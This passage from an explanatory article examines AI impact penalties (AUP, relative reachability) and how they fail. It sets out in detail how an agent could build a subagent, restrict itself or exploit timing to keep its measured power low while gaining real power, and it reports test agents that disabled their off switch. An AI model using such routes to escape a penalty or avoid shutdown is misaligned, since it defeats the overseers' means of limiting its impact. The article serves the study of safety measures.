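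If A is $k$ moves from the nearest teleporter, its attainable utility is $\Omega\gamma^{k+1}$, because the jump takes one extra turn. A starts two moves away, so with $\Omega = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ its attainable utility is 72.9. Moving a step closer would raise this to 81, a penalty of 8.1, and moving a step further away would bring a penalty of 7.3. The blue button gives a reward of only 1, so A zigzags along the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter, and never becomes powerful.

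But A can also build SA in a square to one side. This doesn't look dangerous, because A remains two moves from a teleporter and its best route to the red button is unchanged. Once SA is running, A stops moving, and SA walks to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button. Armstrong calculates that this is worthwhile whenever the walk would take at least three turns longer than building SA.

SA could even dismantle A. If the penalty covers only gains in power, destroying A incurs no penalty. If it also covers losses, SA can first commit itself to teleporting to the red button within two turns if A ever asks. A never asks, but because it could have asked, its attainable utility doesn't fall. The penalty still measures only what the weak A can attain, even though SA can go anywhere.

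### What the inaction baseline still prevents

A can't reset the inaction baseline by standing still. In the grid with two buttons, the penalty always compares $V^A$ with $\gamma^8$, so if SA's later actions change what A could achieve, A is penalized every turn. SA can still take the short corridor. When SA stands beside the red button, it could press it in one move, for a value of $\gamma = 0.9$, but A is still at its starting point, eight moves away, so $V^A$ still equals the baseline of 0.430. As long as A can build SA in fewer than 19 turns, this beats taking the winding corridor. If building takes five turns, the task reward is $0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$, more than four times what A would get by walking.

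The trick works only if A gives up some control over SA. If SA obeyed when A shouted "go south!", A could have the red button pressed in one turn, and its attainable utility would jump to 0.9. A therefore has to fix SA's program early and make it hard to change, since a half-finished robot that A could still reprogram might also count as power.

The penalty can still constrain SA. Suppose the red button lies in the short corridor itself, so that SA has to step on it. A's best way to collect $R$ is then to wait for SA to get there, so $V^A$ climbs towards 1 as SA approaches. With a high penalty, SA would have to go the long way round. Armstrong describes the change as a move from limiting what A is *able* to do to limiting what the robots actually do. He then changes the auxiliary reward so that it is given only if a robot spends an odd number of turns on the red button. SA can now cross the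 button without penalty by pausing on it for one extra turn, but pausing doesn't help A, because A's attainable utility depends on what it could do to collect the reward.

Actual AUP also penalises losses. This makes little difference while A stays intact at its starting point, because A's attainable utility then equals the baseline. But if SA needs to take A's legs, A could no longer walk to the red button. SA would then have to remain under A's orders to some extent and stay close enough to reach the button in eight turns but no sooner, which limits where SA can go. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in one's pocket while carrying a bank card. His most extreme design puts A in a box inside SA, which promises to obey A in circumstances that will never arise.

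In one of Armstrong's variations, A needs no subagent and instead makes itself unable to turn while walking. It can then go down the short corridor without ever becoming better able to reach the red button. This avoids a penalty on gains, but a penalty on losses would still apply, because a robot that cannot turn has lost its access to the button. A subagent allows much finer adjustments.

### Rollouts

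Comparing states one step apart misses delayed effects, with or without a subagent. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch at once gives an attainable utility of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the value they used, $\gamma = 0.996$. Doing nothing for one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on. In their tests, the version of AUP that made only this one-step comparison disabled the switch.

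Rollouts are the proposed remedy. A rollout is an imagined continuation: from the state after the action, and again from the baseline state, one works out what would follow if the agent did nothing for a while, and compares attainable utilities along the way. Krakovna and colleagues average over the whole continuation:

$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V\!\left(s_{t+k}\right)$$

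Here $s_{t+k}$ is the state $k$ steps later if the agent does nothing in between. The penalty now counts putting a vase on a moving belt against the agent, because the vase breaks if the agent puts it there and then does nothing, but not if the agent does nothing from the start.

Rollouts partly solve the subagent problem. A does nothing after it builds SA, so the rollout matches what actually happens, and SA's later behaviour counts when A decides whether to build it. SA can't tell the rollout from reality, so it can't behave well in one and badly in the other. Armstrong concludes that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when A builds SA. In the teleporter example, SA might then not press the red button, but it might still learn to teleport.

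The protection disappears if the rollouts use some other policy. Suppose A does nothing in the baseline but begins each rollout by stepping to the left. A programs SA to preserve A's attainable utility as long as A follows the rollout policy, and to do as it likes once A deviates. A steps left in both continuations, so SA preserves A's attainable utility and building SA incurs no penalty. In reality A stands still, so SA can tell that it is not in a rollout. A incurs no later penalties because, once it does nothing, the actual and baseline states are identical, and so are the rollouts that start from them.

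Armstrong offers this as a reason to use one policy for both purposes, as Turner's group and Krakovna's both did in their published methods. A subagent can escape the penalty completely only if designers make the mistake of using two different policies. The experiments by Turner and colleagues have a smaller gap, because their planning agents looked ahead only to the ninth time step. A subagent that acted only after that step would have looked harmless.

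A commenter on Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argued that rollouts limit the problem further, because A can avoid the penalty only by building subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards. A designer could add a reward for being in any state except the one before SA existed, and SA would then trigger it by doing almost anything. The reply was that the penalty for building SA must also exceed the penalty for other ways of doing the task. This is a fair point, because AUP penalizes nearly everything useful. For instance, if the one-way door is removed, A is penalized for coming too close to the red button at the end of the winding corridor, while a subagent can press the blue button without penalty.

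### What the agent has to be able to do

All of this assumes that A can build SA without using up time or materials. Real construction uses both, and Armstrong concedes that SA would have to make up for them to keep A's attainable utility level. His grids have one auxiliary reward, whereas AUP may use dozens, each with its own limits on what A and SA can do. He expects a highly intelligent subagent to satisfy many constraints at once, but he offers worked examples and a general argument rather than an experiment. The tests by Turner and colleagues don't settle the matter, because their agents could only move, push things and wait.

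One reader doubted that a general-purpose subagent would be so easy to build. If A could more easily build a specialised helper for each auxiliary goal, much of its attainable utility might come from that ability. Using its materials on SA would then lower A's attainable utility for all those goals, and the penalty might rule SA out. This could be avoided only if SA were as useful for each goal, on request, as the helper A could no longer build.

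A and SA must also be able to predict each other. A commenter pointed out that the plan is circular, because SA's behaviour depends on whether A is maximising $R$, but what maximises $R$ depends on how SA behaves. Armstrong answered that A wrote SA's program and knows how it will react, and that the two could agree on a clear signal or A could let SA read its mind. The commenter objected that the usual formalism doesn't allow mind-reading, because it treats an agent's thoughts as separate from its environment. In the grid, SA only needs a simple rule, such as getting out of A's way if A starts to move. If A could have many goals that begin with similar actions, SA might not know for some time which one A was pursuing.

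Finally, SA must be able to hold A back or help it as required, and A's task reward must count what SA achieves. Any robot can trigger the reward at the blue button. If only A could trigger it, Armstrong suggests, SA could cripple A and carry it to the button.

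## Which part of the impact penalty fails, and the proposed repairs

AUP and relative reachability, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues, have the same general form, which makes it easier to find the part that a subagent exploits. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write both as a "value difference". In Armstrong's version this is

$$D = \sum_k w_k\, f\big(V_k(s_t) - V_k(s'_t)\big)$$

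Here $s_t$ is the actual state and $s'_t$ is the baseline state. $V_k$ is how well the agent could do at goal $k$ if it tried, $w_k$ is the weight of that goal, and $f$ turns a change in ability into a penalty. In relative reachability, the goals are to reach each possible state of the world, and $f$ counts only losses. In AUP, the designer picks the goals, and $f$ counts gains and losses alike. The penalty could fail because of the baseline, because of $f$, or because $V_k$ describes the abilities of one particular agent. Armstrong calls measures tied to a particular agent in this way indexical.

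### The baseline

When Armstrong first compared the measures, in February 2020, he mostly blamed the failure on the penalty's reference to one agent. The subagent SA shares A's penalty, but the penalty still refers to A's power, which is easy to keep low when A cooperates.

Victoria Krakovna, lead author on the relative reachability paper, commented that Armstrong should separate the effect of the baseline from that of the deviation measure. She expected attainable utility to be safe under the inaction baseline, and suspected that the stepwise baseline would ruin even "twenty billion questions", Armstrong and Levinstein's measure based on a huge list of variables.

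In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong agreed with her about the stepwise baseline. If A does nothing, no measure that uses this baseline penalizes it, at least in a world without randomness. Twenty billion questions still works under the inaction baseline, because it counts changes to the world regardless of who makes them. But he did not accept that the inaction baseline would repair attainable utility.

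With rollouts, building SA in effect switches A from the stepwise baseline to an inaction baseline, and one commenter noticed that this switch can itself benefit A. A car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so a stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises each turn of the wheel. An inaction baseline does not, so an agent can avoid these penalties by building a subagent to drive. The commenter regarded this as a general fault of rollouts that still needed fixing.

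### Gaining, losing and keeping an ability

Armstrong's mathematical results concern indexical measures under the inaction baseline. Let $v_k$ be the result for goal $k$ when A and SA behave in a given way, and let $\sigma$ be SA's program, which determines how it responds to A's policy $\pi_A$. He compares A's excess power with that of the pair:

$$P^{A}_k=\max_{\pi_A} v_k\big(\pi_A,\sigma(\pi_A)\big)-V_k(s'_t)$$

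$$P^{A,SA}_k=\max_{\pi_A,\,\pi_{SA}} v_k\big(\pi_A,\pi_{SA}\big)-V_k(s'_t)$$

In the first line SA follows its program, and in the second it does whatever is best for goal $k$. SA can still follow its program in the second case, so $P^{A,SA}_k \geq P^A_k$. The designer wants to limit the pair's power but can only measure A's.

Suppose A runs a warehouse, the only auxiliary goal is to ship crates, and A could have shipped 50 a week if it had done nothing beforehand.

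A rule to preserve this ability penalises A for every crate below 50. If A gives its forklifts to SA and can then ship only ten crates, the penalty is 40, unless SA would ship the other 40 on request. Either way, the pair can ship at least as many crates as A can, so limiting A's loss also limits the pair's loss, and the rule still works when there is a subagent.

A rule against gaining ability penalises A for every crate above 50 that it could get shipped. But A can build an SA that could ship 5,000 crates and would refuse to do so for A. A's own ability then stays at 50 crates and its penalty at zero, while the two agents together could ship a hundred times what the designer intended. As in the grid with two buttons, the rule limits only what the agents actually do. If SA shipped 300 crates, A could "achieve" 300 by standing aside, and the penalty would be 250.

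If the rule is to hold ability constant, SA must be willing to raise A's ability to exactly 50. The pair's combined ability can then rise to any level but cannot fall below 50. Armstrong remarks that low impact would have been better served if ability could fall to any level but not rise above 50.

The penalty still limits what the agents do. This limit resembles the "twenty billion questions" approach, but Armstrong considers it weaker because an arbitrary set of auxiliary rewards might hardly change while SA becomes powerful.

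### Three measures compared

Armstrong's summary tables, in *Subagents and impact measures* (2020), apply these results to three measures:

| Measure | Can A build SA? | Does SA neutralise the penalty under the stepwise baseline? | And under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

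The first two measures allow A to build SA because a new, idle robot changes little in the world and makes few states harder to reach. For relative reachability, this assumes that the state description does not record which subagents exist. Attainable utility only "probably" allows A to build SA, because a helper normally adds to A's power and A therefore has to design SA with care.

A reader suggested that AUP could avoid the problem by using the goals of relative reachability, with one auxiliary reward for being in each possible state. The reply was that both measures formally have the same flaw, because a subagent can raise the pair's power without raising A's. In practice the flaw matters only for AUP, which is meant to keep power low, while relative reachability is meant to keep enough power to reach many states. Armstrong also attributes the difference to $f$, not to the choice of goals.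 Changing the goals alone would therefore not help. AUP would also have to stop penalising gains, and that penalty was its main protection against an agent that seeks power.

### Preferences that change over time

In July 2020 Armstrong described a related fault that needs no subagent. A robot starts seven moves from a red button, which again supplies the auxiliary reward, here worth $p$. It receives $r$ for reaching a blue button. The short route takes eight moves and passes within three moves of the red button. The long route takes 46 moves and leads up to 30 moves away from it. Under the stepwise baseline the penalties along the routes add up to

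$$2p(\gamma^3-\gamma^7) \quad\text{and}\quad 2p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{30})$$

or about $0.50p$ and $0.87p$ if $\gamma = 0.9$. But suppose the robot can first block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for $n$ turns, with $n$ greater than 30. It then incurs a single penalty of $p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{n+3})$, which is less than $0.48p$, and takes the short route without any further penalty.

Armstrong says blocking beats both routes, but this depends on the discount factor. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss from blocking is at least $0.22p$, while the loss from the short route is only about $0.08p$. The inaction baseline gives a clearer reason to block, because it always compares the robot with one that is seven moves from the button. The robot therefore gains by making sure it can never get there in fewer than seven turns.

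The robot never wants to press the red button, but it gives up the option to do so because the penalty depends on whether it has that option. Its preferences are inconsistent over time, since it wants its later self to have fewer choices. Armstrong worries that others could exploit such an agent by repeatedly extracting reward from it. The inconsistency also gives the robot a reason to build a subagent if it cannot disable its own controls, because a guard that would stop it from turning south has the same effect on its measured ability.

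In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong concludes that the inconsistency arises because the penalty is defined by the best the agent could do with its own future actions, not because the stepwise baseline resets every turn. If a measure depends only on the current state, the previous state and a fixed rule for the baseline, it is an ordinary reward function, and an agent that maximises such a function has no reason to restrict its later self.

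He adds that this consistency may be only nominal. One can describe a robot that cannot go south as having fewer actions, or as being in a state where the action "south" does nothing. Under the second description, the robot never restricts its actions, although its behavior is the same.

One reader thought the outcome depended on who calculates the penalty. An outside system could calculate it as if the agent had never restricted itself, and blocking would achieve nothing. But if that system took the agent's restrictions into account, the agent might promise never to take a heavily penalised action, and the system would leave such actions out of its calculation if it believed the promise.

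Armstrong's two results point to separate faults. With twenty billion questions and a stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to limit itself, but it can still escape the penalty by staying idle while a subagent acts. The penalty does reward the agent for limiting itself when it uses attainable utility with an inaction baseline, even though that baseline does not reset.

### Penalising the pair, or the agent's own goal

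Armstrong would like to repair the penalty by measuring what A and SA could do together, but the designer would first have to identify the subagent and the policies open to it. In his example, A sets a boulder rolling past the red button instead of building a robot. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder "decided" to go south, and a robot programmed to always go straight ahead is not obviously different. A reader who tried to remove the loophole from the AUP formula found that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula does not distinguish people from subagents.

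Turner proposed a different repair on 27 February 2020, three days after Armstrong's illustrated post. He dropped the auxiliary goals and penalised the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own. An agent usually wants power in order to get more of its own reward $R$, so the penalty should apply to exactly that. His final version subtracts

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')\mid s,\varnothing],\;0\big)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

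where $s'$ is the next state. The numerator leaves out the reward the agent collects immediately, so that the agent can do its task without a penalty for the reward itself. It also leaves out losses, because a mild policy will often give up some of the reward the agent could have had. The denominator is what the agent would lose by pausing for one step. Turner chose it because a very capable agent may already be near its maximum, where a small absolute gain can matter a great deal. He guessed that an agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 of the possible reward by being useful and taking basic security precautions, whereas getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people.

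One might object that the agent now maximises the penalised reward $R_{\text{AUP}}$ and not $R$, so it could find a way to get much better at the former without becoming better at the latter. Turner's answer is that the penalty is never negative. Whatever policy the agent follows, it collects no more penalised reward than unpenalised reward, and the same is true of the best policy:

$$V_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (R_t-\text{penalty}_t)\Big]\;\leq\;\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big]=V_R(s)$$

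Keeping $V_R$ down therefore keeps $V_{R_{\text{AUP}}}$ down too. This blocks the use of a subagent, SA, that holds A back whenever A pursues an auxiliary goal. A lost nothing from this restriction, because it never pursued those goals. Under the new penalty, SA would have to hold A back from the goal A does pursue.

Armstrong found a way around this that depends on timing, which a forum user called Ofer had noticed first. Suppose A needs five turns to build SA, which will then pursue $R$. A programs SA to start work on turn seven whether it is finished on turn five or turn six. If SA is finished on turn five, it restrains A on turn six. Pausing construction for a turn then doesn't delay SA's work, so continuing to build is no better than doing nothing, and the penalty is zero. Once SA exists, A stays idle and still incurs no penalty.

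Armstrong assumes only that building SA is close to the best plan for $R$. If it were exactly the best plan, pausing would be optimal too, and Turner's rule for that case has the agent do nothing.

Turner replied that critics had often declared AUP doomed because of a design choice that turned out to be fixable, and he expected the same here. But he conceded that this problem had persisted through all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder to fix. He also basically agreed with Armstrong's broader point that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can redefine the attainable utility that the penalty measures. Turner's repair still uses the best the agent could do, so it keeps the feature that Armstrong identified as the source of time-inconsistency.

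Turner listed other problems with the formula. It gives the agent a reason to become permanently inactive as soon as possible. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that leaving out immediate reward is safe only if pursuing immediate reward is safe. Turner also left open whether the formula would produce mild behaviour in a rich environment. His only check used the small off-switch level from his earlier experiments, where the agent left the switch alone if $\lambda$ was above 0.125.

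### What the experiments tested

Turner and colleagues had tested the original AUP in five small grid levels. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps, and the agents learned from 6,000 episodes with 30 random auxiliary rewards. An agent passed a level if it achieved the best available outcome without causing a particular side effect. The variants of AUP show what each design choice contributes:

| Side effect to avoid | AUP | AUP, losses only | AUP, inaction baseline | Relative reachability |
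|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Bumping into a pacing person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Disabling the off switch | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back to break | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Blocking a moving pallet | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

An ordinary learning agent failed the first three levels. In Armstrong's results, a penalty on losses and an inaction baseline are the two choices that remain effective against a subagent, but the table shows that each fails a level that standard AUP passes. Relative reachability, which combined the two choices in this test, failed both levels, although Krakovna and colleagues found that it passes the vase level if the calculation does not discount distant states.

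Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine whether cells live or die. The agent earned points for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The surrounding green cells did not affect its points. The side-effect score measured how much the final pattern of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent.

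AUP used a single auxiliary reward here. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it observed into one number, which became the reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to estimate its attainable utility for that reward, and only then trained on the task with the penalty. The comparison is with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

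| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | Higher | 28% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

A simpler penalty, which applied to any difference from the starting state, did better than AUP on side effects in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. In the third task, where the surroundings change on their own, it usually earned nothing. AUP also needed a suitable weight $\lambda$, since the agent stopped moving at high values.

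Neither set of experiments tested whether an agent would build a subagent. In the small grids, the agent had no way to build one. In SafeLife, the agent could create living cells, and a pattern of cells could in theory act as a machine, since the Game of Life can carry out any computation on an infinite grid. But SafeLife's grid is finite, and its tasks gave the agent no evident reason to build such a machine. The results support AUP as a way to reduce accidental damage by agents of modest ability, which is a different problem from the one Armstrong raised.

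### Later work on impact penalties

By 2021 Turner was less hopeful about using impact measures to control very capable AI. He told AXRP that even if the permitted impact were set perfectly, competing companies would each be tempted to raise it a little. He also doubted that a safe AI should be described as maximising an objective. He has since added a warning to his February 2020 proposal, saying that it is a misconception to treat a reward function as a specification of an agent's goal. Training with a penalty may therefore not produce an agent that tries to keep the penalty low. In that case, both the penalty's protection and Armstrong's way around it would need a new argument.

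More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the attainable utilities in the formula with arbitrary scoring functions and guarantees a limit on the rate of violations. The choice of scoring function could matter for subagents, but adjusting the method's $\lambda$ would not help if a subagent held the measured change at zero, because $\lambda$ only multiplies that change.

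Nayebi's low-impact term, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, departs further from AUP than its name, "belief-AUP", suggests. In the single-step version, each auxiliary function gives a score to the state of the world, and the penalty is the average change in the expected scores:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]\Big|$$

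Here $b$ is the agent's belief about the state before it acts, and $b'$ is its belief afterwards. The formula contains no maximum over the agent's future policies, so in Armstrong's terms it is closer to twenty billion questions than to attainable utility. Its baseline is an unchanged world, so if a designer applied the same comparison at every step, A would be penalized for whatever SA did, even if A did nothing. A would also be penalized for changes caused by the weather or other people, so it would have a reason to prevent those too.

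*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses a baseline differently, to judge how well an agent performs. It compares this approach with a 2021 proposal in which the reference is an agent that hands every decision to a human. Damage would lower such a performance score whether the agent or its subagent caused it. But someone must be able to score the outcome correctly, which impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary.
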